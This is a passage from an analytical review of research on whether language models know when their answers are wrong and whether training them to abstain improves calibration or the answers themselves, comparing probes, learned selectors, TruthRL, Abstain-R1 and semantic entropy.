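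Multiple choice may be the easier case. The model's uncertainty is reflected in how it divides its probability among four letters, and Kapoor and colleagues found that the probability of the top letter was already a good guide to correctness. In an open-ended answer, the model splits its probability among phrasings, such as "George Eliot" and "Mary Ann Evans", and no single quantity needed to choose the next word represents whether the answer is true.

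Still, a weak probe doesn't prove that the information was missing. This one read only the last layer, and the signal could have been in an earlier layer or in a form that a small classifier couldn't decode. The result supports only the narrower claim that, for the kind of question people actually ask a chatbot, a simple classifier could not reliably detect the model's uncertainty from its last layer.

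Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, found a larger gap between using a separate component to judge what a model can solve and training the model itself to do so. They trained models to decide, before answering, whether to attempt a problem or hand it to a stronger system. They compared these decisions with the model's actual success over five attempts, using macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to the problems the model could solve and those it couldn't. On maths problems, two Qwen3 models scored 0.62 to 0.73 when a separate probe or adapter made the decision, and 0.84 to 0.85 when reinforcement learning changed the model's own weights.

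Changing the weights can also damage the problem-solving ability that the model is supposed to assess. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models on the decisions alone, the models kept on average only 34% of their maths performance and 20% of their science performance. Reinforcement learning preserved both. A model that can solve almost nothing can assess itself very accurately by declining every question, so Yang and colleagues measured each trained model against what it could still solve.

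### A selector for a frozen model

The cleanest recent evidence that marks can improve discrimination comes from Terven and colleagues. They froze one model, Qwen3-14B, and had it produce a best answer to each test question. Several filters then decided which answers to release. Because every filter received the same answers, any difference in their results had to come from selection.

The ordinary filter used P(True), the model's own probability that a proposed answer is true. The learned selector was a copy of the same model with a LoRA adapter. To create its training data, Terven and colleagues had the frozen model answer each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions four times, once by always taking the most likely token and three times by sampling. They trained the selector on these 8,000 labeled answers to predict whether each answer was correct, given only the question and the answer. They then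 calibrated both filters on another 500 questions and tested them on 2,000 more.

The selector raised the AUROC from 0.779 to 0.852. The old score ranked a wrong answer above a right one in about 22% of pairs, and the selector did so in about 15%. Averaged over confidence thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, coverage rose from 20.2% to 30.9% and selective risk fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. This is improvement (b) in the example of the model with 60 right answers out of 100, a better ranking of the same answers.

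The 8,000 extra marks alone do not explain why the selector did better. Terven and colleagues gave the same marks to a logistic regression whose only input was the old P(True) score, and it reached 20.1% coverage at 23.0% risk, almost exactly the ordinary filter's result. The selector's gain therefore could not have come from converting the old score into better probabilities. Calibration did make the old probabilities much more accurate, cutting their mean squared error from 0.314 to 0.189, but the AUROC stayed at 0.779.

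The control can't show where the new information came from. A logistic regression on one score only rescales it, which here left the order of the answers unchanged and would have done so with any number of marks. The selector could use anything that Qwen3-14B computes about a question and an answer, including existing signals that P(True) reflects badly. A probe on the frozen model's activations, trained on the same 8,000 marks, would have been a stricter test. If the probe had also reached 0.852, the selector's information would already have been in the model before the selector was trained.

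The average over two thresholds also flatters the gain in coverage. These are the separate results, including those on NQ-Open, a collection of questions that people typed into Google:

| Questions | Threshold | P(True) filter: coverage | P(True) filter: risk | Selector: coverage | Selector: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.65 | 40.2% | 23.0% | about 41% | 16.2% |
| TriviaQA | 0.85 | 0.1% | 0% | 20.9% | 11.3% |
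| NQ-Open | 0.65 | 21.2% | 63.2% | 14.7% | 45.7% |
| NQ-Open | 0.85 | 0.2% | 100% | 4.3% | 33.8% |

At the higher threshold, the P(True) filter released only two of the 2,000 TriviaQA answers, so nearly all of the rise in average coverage comes from that threshold. The lower threshold gives a more convincing comparison, because the P(True) filter and the selector answered almost the same share of questions. The selector did clearly better there, with about 685 right answers and 133 wrong ones, compared with about 620 right and 185 wrong for the P(True) filter.

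Training the answering model went less well. Terven and colleagues tested four variants of reinforcement learning, with three random seeds each, and none of the planned comparisons between variants gave a clear result. The best variant answered 27.6% of TriviaQA questions with a risk of 22.1%. The reward may be part of the problem. For a threshold *t*, a correct answer earned 1 − *t*, an error lost *t* and an abstention earned nothing. Training then compared each response's reward with the average of the others in its group. If every response in the group is an answer, raising *t* from 0.65 to 0.85 lowers every reward by 0.2. The comparison cancels this out, so the model gets no signal that errors now carry a larger penalty.

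These runs used only 504 questions and, unlike Reflection AI's training of Beam, did not begin with examples of abstention, so they are weak evidence against reinforcement learning in general. But in this experiment, all the support for learned self-assessment comes from a separate selector, not from a model that learned to abstain.

### What carries over to other questions

A model that has learned to tell its right answers from its wrong ones should also be able to do so on questions unlike those in its training. On NQ-Open, the selector ranked answers far better than P(True), with an AUROC of 0.787 against 0.648. But under the scoring rule above, the selector averaged −0.012 points per question and the P(True) filter −0.031, both worse than the 0 earned by always abstaining. The selector released answers it rated at least 65% likely to be right, and 54% of them were. It had kept much of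 its ability to rank answers but now overestimated how likely the best ones were to be right.

Other experiments show the same split between discrimination and calibration. Xiao and colleagues trained a predictor on MMLU and tested it on TriviaQA, where its AUROC of 0.896 matched that of a predictor trained on TriviaQA itself. Its calibration error was higher, at 0.105 compared with 0.023, but recalibrating it with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the error to 0.031. Kapoor and colleagues tested their trained models on programming problems, which were not in the training data. LLaMA-2 7B solved only 3.2% of the problems. Training raised its AUROC on them from 0.569 to 0.800, but its calibration error was 46.4%, worse than the 41.0% of the untrained method. For Mistral 7B, both measures improved.

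A developer can repair calibration with a small set of marked answers from the new subject. It is harder to check whether the ranking is based on how likely the answers are to be correct. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions. They compared the predictions with the probability that the model gave to the correct option and with its consistency, meaning how far it concentrated its probability on a single option, right or wrong. When a model reliably picks the same wrong answer, its consistency is high but the probability it gives to the correct option is low.

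On arithmetic questions close to the training data, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). On medical questions about new topics, it correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model was highly confident about many questions that it almost always got wrong. It had learned something about where it errs near its training data, but further away it had learned to report how consistent its answers were, which you could also measure by sampling the untrained model several times.

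Yax and colleagues report that training raised the average correlation between confidence and accuracy from 0.04 to 0.73. That increase overstates how much self-knowledge the training created, because the 0.04 is for confidence that the untrained models stated in words. The medical results imply a much higher baseline. If one quantity has a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy, then consistency and accuracy must have a correlation of at least 0.94 × 0.81 − √((1 − 0.94²)(1 − 0.81²)), or about 0.56. The consistency of Qwen3.5-9B's answers was therefore correlated with their accuracy at least this strongly before any training.

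The marking is another weak point. Exact matching can reject correct answers, so Terven and colleagues later reviewed 150 responses. Of the 62 that matching had marked wrong, they judged 40 correct, 19 wrong and 3 unclear. These counts don't give the error rate for the whole test, because the sample was chosen to cover different kinds of case. The review was also done by one person, who checked labels proposed by ChatGPT. With the corrections, the selector's advantage on TriviaQA barely changed. Its score on NQ-Open rose to −0.004, which is too close to zero to tell whether the true value is positive or negative.

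The same marking scheme had produced the 8,000 training examples, so training rewards the selector for learning which true answers come in the expected wording, as well as which answers are true. P(True) estimates only whether an answer is true, so a test marked by exact matching favours the selector. Correcting 150 responses isn't enough to show how much of the rise in AUROC this accounts for, but regrading all the responses by meaning would be.

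### Whether the model learns about itself

A model that predicts its own errors may know that the question is hard, may recognize that its answer is false, or may know something about itself in particular. Only the last would be self-knowledge, and much of the evidence for self-knowledge fits the other two explanations equally well.

Kapoor and colleagues tested this by keeping the marks but replacing the model's answers in the training data with other, incorrect ones, so that only the question could help predict the mark. This predictor was much worse than one trained on the real answers, but it did about as well as the probe on frozen features. In another test, Mistral 7B learned to predict LLaMA-2 7B's errors better than LLaMA-2 7B learned to predict its own. Classifiers built on general-purpose text embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text and don't use either model's internal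 state, also matched the probe. The probe may therefore have detected something about the questions and answers rather than about the model.

In the R-Tuning experiments, Zhang, Diao and colleagues gave their training questions to a different model, GPT-3.5. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, GPT-3.5's answers varied more on the questions that the smaller models had missed. They took this as support for their way of dividing the data. It also means a model could learn to say "I am unsure" by recognising questions that are hard for language models in general. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) argues that such shortcuts have inflated some earlier reports of self-awareness.

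Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a test of introspection must require privileged access, meaning that nobody could pass it by looking at the input alone. They re-examined experiments in which models had seemed to report on their own internal states, and found that simple classifiers given only the input did as well as the models. Those experiments did not concern the correctness of answers, but the same control applies. To show that a model knows its own errors, researchers must show that it predicts them better than an equally capable outsider.

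By that standard, Xiao and colleagues found almost no self-knowledge. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU. When the predictor saw the answer, Qwen did better for both models, probably because it knew more of the right answers. When the predictor saw only the question, the two were about equally accurate, at 77.6% and 78.2%. But the models answer 78.3% and 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate or better. If neither predictor found much signal of any kind, their similar accuracy is weak evidence about private signals.

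Xiao and colleagues got a stronger result in the same work when they trained Qwen3-8B on the marked answers of eight models, including its own. This pooled predictor was better at telling Qwen3-8B's right answers from its wrong ones than a version trained only on Qwen3-8B's answers, with an AUROC of 0.867 against 0.835. The lead may be because it was trained on about eight times as many marked answers, but seven eighths of those came from other models and would have been of little use if each model's errors were specific to that model. The pooled predictor also did better on Phi-3-mini, whose answers were not in its training data, than a predictor trained specifically on Phi-3-mini (0.876 against 0.853).

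Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, point out a flaw in comparisons like these. Two models tend to be both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. An outside model that could perfectly predict its own errors, but had no information about the other model's, could therefore predict the other model's success with about 80% accuracy by reporting on itself. So when an outside model predicts a model's success as well as the model itself does, that doesn't prove the model lacks private knowledge. Both may have private knowledge of their own errors that also helps predict the other's.

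To get around this, they trained probes on the activations of three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters as each read a question, before it answered. They then tested the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, probes on a model's own activations now beat probes on another model's in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The advantage was absent in the early layers and grew with depth, as one would expect if it reflected whether the model had retrieved a fact. The advantage did not appear on maths problems, perhaps because the difficulty of a maths problem can be judged from the problem itself.

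On current evidence, a model's private information about whether it will recall a fact adds only a little to what an outsider can infer. It closed about 5% of the distance between the outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score. Ashuach and colleagues also tested a larger model as a rival outsider. The published TriviaQA differences from that test imply that, on the disputed questions, the three original models' self-probes had AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 averaged over layers (0.50 is chance), and roughly 0.53 to 0.59 at the best layers. These are the hardest cases by design, and a better probe might extract more.

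The best evidence for a larger private component comes from the models that Yang and colleagues trained to attempt or delegate problems. A model might have learned only which problems are hard in general, so they compared its decisions on 722 programming problems with its own pass rate and that of an unrelated model, OLMoE. The decisions correlated with the model's own pass rate at 0.22 to 0.32 after controlling for OLMoE's, but with OLMoE's at only 0.04 to 0.09 after controlling for the model's own. The decisions also beat a rule that delegated the same number of problems by choosing the ones OLMoE did worst on.

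That comparison depends on how well OLMoE's pass rate measures difficulty. OLMoE is a small model from another family, and a problem can be hard for most models without this showing in OLMoE's pass rate. Any such difficulty would appear as a link between the decisions and the tested model's own success, and so would look like self-knowledge. Ashuach and colleagues found that outside probes did best when they came from the strongest neighbour, which suggests repeating the test with several comparators close to the tested model in ability.

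A selector that recognises hard questions and false answers is useful to a developer who only wants fewer false answers, even if it has learned nothing about the model whose answers it judges. But this distinction affects what one can say the model has learned. Terven and colleagues trained a copy of the answering model as the selector, and they did not try a different model of similar ability. If a different model trained on the same 8,000 marks also reached an AUROC of 0.852, the selector would still have learned something real, but its knowledge would be about questions and answers, and another model could have supplied it.

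## The view that training to abstain also improves the answers

The selector that Terven and colleagues trained could only choose among answers that a frozen model had already written. Abstention training changes the model itself, so it could also improve the model's answers, and several groups report that it does. If they are right, the trained model shows improvement (c), meaning that it can correctly answer questions it used to get wrong.

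The number of right answers is a better guide than selective accuracy to whether training to abstain improves a model's answers. Withholding answers can't raise that number, so a model that abstains more often and still gives more right answers must have changed some of its answers or started giving right answers that it used to withhold.

### How TruthRL scores a response

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with web pages. A larger language model compared each response with a reference answer. As before, the reward was +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error.

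TruthRL uses GRPO, as Beam's training did. Here GRPO scores each response by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, and it makes responses with positive scores more likely. Wei and colleagues also tried a two-level reward, which gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. Here are the scores for three groups of eight responses:

| Eight responses | Reward | Correct answer | Abstention | Error |
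|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 abstentions, 4 errors | Three-level | – | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| | Two-level | – | 0 | 0 |
| 4 correct, 4 abstentions | Three-level | +1.00 | −1.00 | – |
| | Two-level | +1.00 | −1.00 | – |
| 1 correct, 3 abstentions, 4 errors | Three-level | +1.98 | +0.54 | −0.90 |
| | Two-level | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |

With three reward levels, an abstention scores higher than an error and lower than a correct answer. Training makes abstention more likely when errors outnumber correct answers in the group. Wei and colleagues say that any group containing a correct answer discourages abstention, but the last group in the table contains one and still encourages it.

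With a two-level reward, an abstention earns the same as an error. If no response in a group is correct, the model learns nothing from that group, and if some are correct, every abstention scores below the group's average. The reward therefore never makes abstention more likely, and the abstention rate soon fell almost to zero in training.

Both rewards reinforce a correct answer whenever the group also contains a worse response. TruthRL therefore trains the model to answer correctly as much as to abstain.

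### What happened to the right answers

Wei and colleagues tested the models on four sets of questions, with and without retrieved documents. The figures below are averages over the four sets, as shares of all questions. (They call the share of wrong answers the hallucination rate.)

| Setting | Version | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no documents | Prompted only | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
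| | Two-level reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| | TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |
| Llama, no documents | Prompted only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| | Two-level reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| | TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen, with documents | Prompted only | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% |
| | Two-level reward | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% |
| | TruthRL | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |
| Llama, with documents | Prompted only | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
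| | Two-level reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| | TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

TruthRL removed more than 60% of the wrong answers in every setting, but it gave more right answers than the prompted model only for Llama with documents. In the other three settings, the share of right answers fell by 1 to 4 points.

Llama's rise is real, though. On Natural Questions, one of the four sets, its right answers went from 44.9% to 53.7% with documents. The prompted model had abstained on only 4.4% of those questions. Even if it could have answered all of these correctly, another 4.4% of the questions must have gone from wrong to right.

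The small losses elsewhere may also hide some improvement. Without documents, Llama's abstention rate rose by 33.7 points, while its share of right answers fell by only 1.1 points. If its answers had stayed the same, it would have withheld 61% of its wrong answers and just 3% of its right ones. That would be remarkably accurate sorting, so it seems more likely that some answers improved or that the model stopped withholding some good ones. Zhang and colleagues compared TruthRL with filters at matched coverage and also attribute part of its advantage to better answers.

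It makes sense that documents help, because a model can learn to read them more carefully on one set of questions and apply that skill to another. Learning arbitrary facts, such as some people's birthdays, doesn't help it with others. Beam had to answer from memory, which may be why Reflection AI saw no rise in right answers when it trained Beam with an equivalent reward. So even Llama's gain looks more like better use of documents than new facts in the weights.

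The two-level reward is some evidence against the view that abstention itself helps, because it produced the most right answers in all four settings with almost no abstention. Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining on CRAG, with documents. As that reward rose from −0.5 to 0 to +0.5 points, Llama's abstention rate rose from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7%, and its share of right answers fell from 57.7% to 56.6% to 50.5%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) similarly describes the abstention reward as a way to trade off accuracy against hallucinations.

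### Abstain-R1 and questions with something missing

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) reports higher accuracy alongside better abstention, but it studies a different kind of abstention. Its unanswerable questions are clear in meaning but rest on a false premise or lack a necessary condition, such as a maths problem that asks for *x*² + *y* without defining *y*. The model should say "I don't know" and explain what is missing.

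They started from Qwen2.5 3B and fine-tuned it on 4,600 worked examples written by DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. They then used GRPO on maths problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. On an answerable problem, a correct answer earned 1 point, an error 0 and an abstention −1. On an unanswerable one, abstaining earned 0.3, with another 0.7 for a correct explanation. (A correctly formatted response earned a further point in both cases.)

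Unlike TruthRL's reward, this one scores abstaining on a hard but answerable problem lower than a wrong answer. It trains the model to detect when a question is missing information, but gives it no incentive to abstain when it lacks a fact.

| Version | Right, answerable | Wrong, answerable | Abstained, answerable | Abstained, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 32.4% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
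| Worked examples only | 55.4% | 27.3% | 17.3% | 51.9% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 53.3% | 34.2% | 12.5% | 65.1% |
| Both (Abstain-R1) | 57.2% | 22.4% | 20.4% | 68.1% |
| Both, without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 32.0% | 0.5% | 4.4% |

Accuracy on answerable questions rose by 8.4 points, and abstention on unanswerable ones rose by 58.7 points. On Abstain-QA, a set of questions from outside the training data, accuracy rose only from 52.9% to 53.3%, while abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 30.0% to 40.1%.

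The worked examples, used before reinforcement learning began, account for 6.6 of the 8.4 points. They include DeepSeek-V3's reasoning, so the small model may just have learned to reason more like the large one. The starting model had also abstained on 18.8% of the answerable questions. If it had answered those too and been right on 60% of them, as it was on the questions it did answer, its accuracy on all the answerable questions would have been about 60%, higher than the 57.2% that Abstain-R1 reached while abstaining.

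When Liang and colleagues left the unanswerable questions out of training, accuracy rose to 67.5%. The resulting model almost never abstained, so the comparison is not quite fair to Abstain-R1, which would match that accuracy if it answered the answerable questions it declined and got half of them right. But these results show no sign that learning to abstain improved the answers.

### Weighting facts by how well the model knows them

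Ordinary fine-tuning on reference answers may teach a model to answer confidently without any basis if it doesn't know the facts behind those answers. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) describes knowledge-weighted fine-tuning, which reduces the influence of examples the model doesn't know.

The researchers first had Llama 3.2 3B answer each training question five times. They then weighted each question by (*n* + 1) / 6, where *n* is the number of correct answers. A question the model always got right had a weight of 1. If the model never got a question right, its weight was 1/6, and the researchers also added an "I don't know" marker after the reference answer.

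The marker comes after the answer, so the trained model still writes an answer when it is unsure. The accuracy figures count every answer, marked or not, so they measure full-coverage accuracy directly, unlike the results from TruthRL and Abstain-R1.

| Version | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Weighting without the marker | 39.2% | 41.2% |
| Weighting with the marker | 37.0% | 40.0% |

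These are averages over general, medical and science questions. Weighting raised accuracy by a little over one percentage point, and adding the marker removed most or all of that gain. Llama still learned to flag its errors fairly well, even though its answers barely improved. On the general questions, 92% of the answers it marked were wrong, and it marked only 11% of its right answers.

Differences this small could be partly chance, and the results for individual subjects are mixed. Weighting without the marker helped Llama on science questions (65.9% against 62.7%) but not on general ones (30.5% against 31.0%).

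### Why the answers might improve

The simplest explanation for the better answers is that the training rewards correct ones. If so, a model should improve just as much when abstaining earns no reward, and it should improve more on questions it can work out than on those it must answer from memory. The results for the two-level reward and for the version of Abstain-R1 trained without unanswerable questions fit both predictions.

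In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small model on logic puzzles where it could either give a safe verdict, which always earned a reward, or attempt a harder one, which earned a reward only if a program accepted the supporting work. The safe verdict stood in for "I don't know". In a control set of runs, they rewarded attempts at random, at the rate the starting model had succeeded, so the expected reward was initially the same in both sets. The model's attempts improved when the reward depended on being correct but stayed at their starting level when it was random, so having a safe alternative to guessing did not improve the attempts by itself.

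A different explanation is that abstention training avoids teaching the model answers it has no basis for. If so, it should improve on ordinary fine-tuning, but not necessarily on the model before any fine-tuning. Two results give this some support. Without documents, ordinary fine-tuning in the TruthRL experiments lowered Llama's right answers from 32.1% to 24.8%, and knowledge weighting did slightly better than equal weighting. But if unfamiliar facts only did harm, removing them should help most. In the knowledge-weighting experiments, training Llama only on questions it already seemed to know gave an average accuracy of 36.9%, below the 38.0% from ordinary fine-tuning. The explanation also does little to account for TruthRL, which never trains the model to copy a reference answer.

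Abstention might also improve reasoning, because a model that doesn't have to commit to an answer could check a guess instead of defending it. If so, its reasoning should get longer or better, and the gains should be largest on problems with several steps. Abstain-R1's responses grew slightly longer at first and then steadily shorter, even as accuracy rose. This is evidence against longer reasoning, although short abstentions could explain some of the decrease.

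There is a little more support for the claim that the training improves reasoning. A language model judged whether the reasoning in Llama's responses was useful for reaching the answer, and TruthRL raised the share that passed from 50.2% to 56.6%. But before training, the reasoning passed in 92% of correct responses, 12.1% of wrong ones and none of the abstentions. At those rates, TruthRL's mix of responses would score 54.4%, so about two thirds of the rise would be expected from more right answers and fewer wrong ones. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that TruthRL did not train on, accuracy rose only from 83.0% to 84.6%.

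### When a model stops answering

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that penalizing errors during training can push a model to abstain on nearly every question, including ones it can answer.

Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions right and 20% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. A correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 4.5. Answering an easy question earns 0.45 points on average, and answering a hard one loses 3.4. The model should answer only the easy ones. But if training adjusts a general willingness to answer all questions, the losses on hard questions lower it much more than the gains on easy ones raise it.

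Once the model rarely answers, it has almost no way to recover, because training can reward answering only when the model answers. If *p* is its probability of answering, the gradient is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is one half but vanishes as *p* approaches zero, falling to about 0.001 when *p* is one in a thousand. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, but Che and colleagues prove that the penalty's corrective pull contains the same factor, so it fades too. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from −1.475 towards zero, so training appears to be succeeding.

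They tested this on Qwen2.5 1.5B, using 500 questions that it answered with high accuracy. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 in all three runs. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control that removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, the median stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter model's probability of answering fell as quickly, stayed near zero for about 6,000 steps and then recovered.

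This is strong evidence that abstention can change greatly while the underlying answers stay almost the same. The setting was artificial, however, because the model had to choose between answering and refusing with its first token, and Che and colleagues mixed the questions so that answering everything would lose points.

GRPO can make matters worse by removing the effect of the penalty's size. If seven of eight responses abstain and one is wrong, the wrong one gets a normalized score of −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 point or 9, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. When answers are this rare, a developer who sets the penalty so that the model answers only above 90% confidence is in effect training it towards a threshold of 50%.

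TruthRL avoids that distortion because its penalty is already 1 point. Che and colleagues suggest that it also avoided collapse because answering did not lose points on its training questions. This is plausible for CRAG with documents, where the prompted Llama answered 48.8% of questions correctly and 43.5% incorrectly. But when Wei and colleagues graded the answers with simple rules instead of a language model, Llama abstained on 96.4% of CRAG questions and got none right. A strict grader rejects some correct answers, so answering earns fewer points than it should.

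Bottman and Oblomkov found that better answers can sometimes prevent a collapse. In one set of runs, attempts initially earned 5% less reward on average than the safe verdict. All four models gave up most of their attempts at first, but their answers improved enough that they began attempting more puzzles again. They ended up attempting 68% to 85% of the puzzles where an attempt was the honest choice. When rewards were random, all four collapsed. Better answers can therefore cause a model to abstain less, which is the reverse of abstention causing better answers.

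### Better refusals without better answers

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, trained Qwen2.5 7B to refuse questions it couldn't answer and tested it with different sets of documents. One of their methods was R-Tuning, which they implemented with "I don't know" as the target for questions outside the model's knowledge.

Without documents, R-Tuning raised the refusal rate from 2.7% to 19.0%. The F1 score for refusals, which measures how well a model refuses the right questions and no others, rose from 0.085 to 0.335. But the model became worse at answering, with selective accuracy falling from 41.1% to 39.5% and accuracy on questions within the original model's knowledge falling from 57.9% to 44.4%.

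When all ten documents were irrelevant, R-Tuning raised selective accuracy from 16.8% to 29.4%, but the model refused 68% of the questions it should have answered, up from 36%. Its confidence also became less accurate. Zhou and colleagues got a larger gain from training that contained no refusals. After learning only from helpful documents and correct answers, the model answered every question in the same test and got 40.0% right. This suggests that the benefit comes from practice at answering rather than from learning to abstain.

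The results depend on the method. Another version learned, when given irrelevant documents, to answer if the model already knew the answer and to refuse if it didn't. Without documents, it refused 10.3% of questions and its selective accuracy rose to 45.0%, while it gave about as many right answers as before. Training a model to refuse doesn't have to make its answers worse, but better refusals don't show that its answers have improved.

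### One reward for two kinds of success

The main difficulty in interpreting TruthRL's results is that its training rewards both correct answers and abstaining. If the trained model answers better, the reward for correct answers may be the whole cause.

The two-level reward removes the incentive to abstain, but it doesn't fully separate the two effects, because the resulting models also answer far more questions. In the four settings above, TruthRL would match the two-level model's accuracy if it correctly answered between 12% and 22% of the questions it declines. That seems quite possible. A higher rate would mean that learning to abstain had helped, and a lower one that it had done harm. To find out, Wei and colleagues would have to make both models answer every question.

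## Whether the uncertainty is in the model before training

If a model already separates its right answers from its wrong ones, abstention training only has to connect that separation to the words "I don't know". If it doesn't, training has to create the separation. Researchers who accept all the same results can still disagree about which of these happens, because uncertainty can be "already there" in at least three senses:

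- It is visible if it shows in the model's outputs, meaning its text or its token probabilities. Anyone who can run the model can measure it without training anything.
- It is readable if a small classifier can pick it up from the activations while the model's weights stay the same.
- It is trainable if the model can compute it only after its weights change.

Visible uncertainty is enough to support the deflationary view. Uncertainty that is only trainable favours the view that a model must learn to recognise its errors, even if most of what it uses to do so comes from pretraining. Readable uncertainty is the hardest to interpret because a probe learns from answers labelled right or wrong, and those labels contain information that the model may not have.

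### What a trained reader gets from its labels

Suppose a model correctly answers 45 of 50 questions about capital cities and 15 of 50 about the founding years of companies. A probe that detects only the topic can learn from the labels that answers about capitals are usually right. Suppose it gives every answer about a capital the same high score and every answer about a founding year the same low one. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 2,400 pairs. The probe scores the right answer higher in 1,575 of them and ties in 750, so its AUROC is 0.81.

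That result would be respectable for a probe that detected uncertainty, but this one only distinguishes questions about capitals from questions about companies. The information that the model is likely to get founding years wrong came from whoever marked the answers.

Testing the probe on new questions doesn't expose the problem, because the topic probe would do just as well on new questions about capitals and founding years. New questions only rule out memorisation, which is also a risk because a linear probe that takes 4,096 activations as input can generally fit any pattern of right and wrong answers, even a random one, on up to 4,097 questions.

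A trained reader can also do well without seeing the model's activations. The pooled predictor that Xiao and colleagues built from Qwen3-8B received only the question, the response and the name of the model that wrote it. On MMLU, its AUROC was 0.265 higher than that of Llama3-70B's own confidence, although Llama3-70B is a much larger model. Some of the predictor's success came from how responses were phrased. A trained reader's information may therefore come from the model, the labels or the reader's own knowledge, and the AUROC doesn't show which.

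A method without labels has fewer sources of information. If a model's sampled answers agree more when they are right than when they are wrong, the model produced that pattern. Researchers may use a few labels to decide how many samples to draw, but a few such choices can add only a few bits of information from the labels. A modest AUROC from sampling can therefore be better evidence about the model's own uncertainty than a higher AUROC from a probe, which is trained on labels.

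### What the outputs show

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) provided the classic evidence for visible uncertainty in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They tested Anthropic models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, mostly straight from pretraining, so chat training can't explain the results. The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, but this depended on the format. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration much worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

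For open-ended answers, "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" introduced P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true. With no worked examples in the prompt, these probabilities were badly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. Adding example answers correctly labeled true or false improved calibration more than it improved the model's ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. The labels seem to have corrected the probabilities, while most of the ranking ability was already in the model.

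P(True) improved on short-answer questions when the prompt also included five of the model's own samples. For instance, when the model judged whether James Monroe was the third US president, the prompt also listed its other answers, two of which were Thomas Jefferson. The largest models' answers were right much more often when P(True) was above 50% than they were overall, and this gap grew with model size.

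Kadavath and colleagues also tested models after reinforcement learning from human feedback, and these models' probabilities seemed badly calibrated. Adjusting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three sets of questions. Since a single constant corrected most of the miscalibration, the training probably distorted the model's confidence without destroying much of the information behind it.

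Sampling gives a stronger result and needs no labels. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) measured semantic entropy, the spread of meanings among ten sampled answers, using GPT-3.5 to judge whether two answers meant the same. They tested it on six open chat and instruction-tuned models with five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and school maths.

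| Method | Labels used | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | None | 0.790 |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | None | 0.691 |
| P(True), with sampled answers shown | Up to 20 examples in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Logistic regression on the final hidden state | 400 training questions per set | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy beat both methods that use labels, though it uses none itself. The regression did even worse when it was trained on questions from a different set than the test questions. Given the argument about labels, these results are good evidence that a lot of uncertainty about short factual answers is visible in a model's outputs before it is trained to abstain.

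Four hundred questions is very few for a classifier with thousands of inputs, so its result is not evidence that the activations contain less information than the outputs. Semantic entropy also benefits from some outside information in GPT-3.5, which may include the fact that two names belong to the same person. But semantic entropy uses GPT-3.5 only to check whether two answers match, not whether either is true, so this information can't account for much of the result.

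Farquhar and colleagues suggest that language models are even better at recognising their ignorance than Kadavath and colleagues had argued, but "they just don’t know they know what they don’t know". By this they mean that repeated sampling reveals uncertainty that the model does not report when asked. Even if all of this information can be detected before training, abstention training could still be useful, because it could teach the model to express in one response the uncertainty that otherwise takes ten responses to detect.

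### What a probe can read

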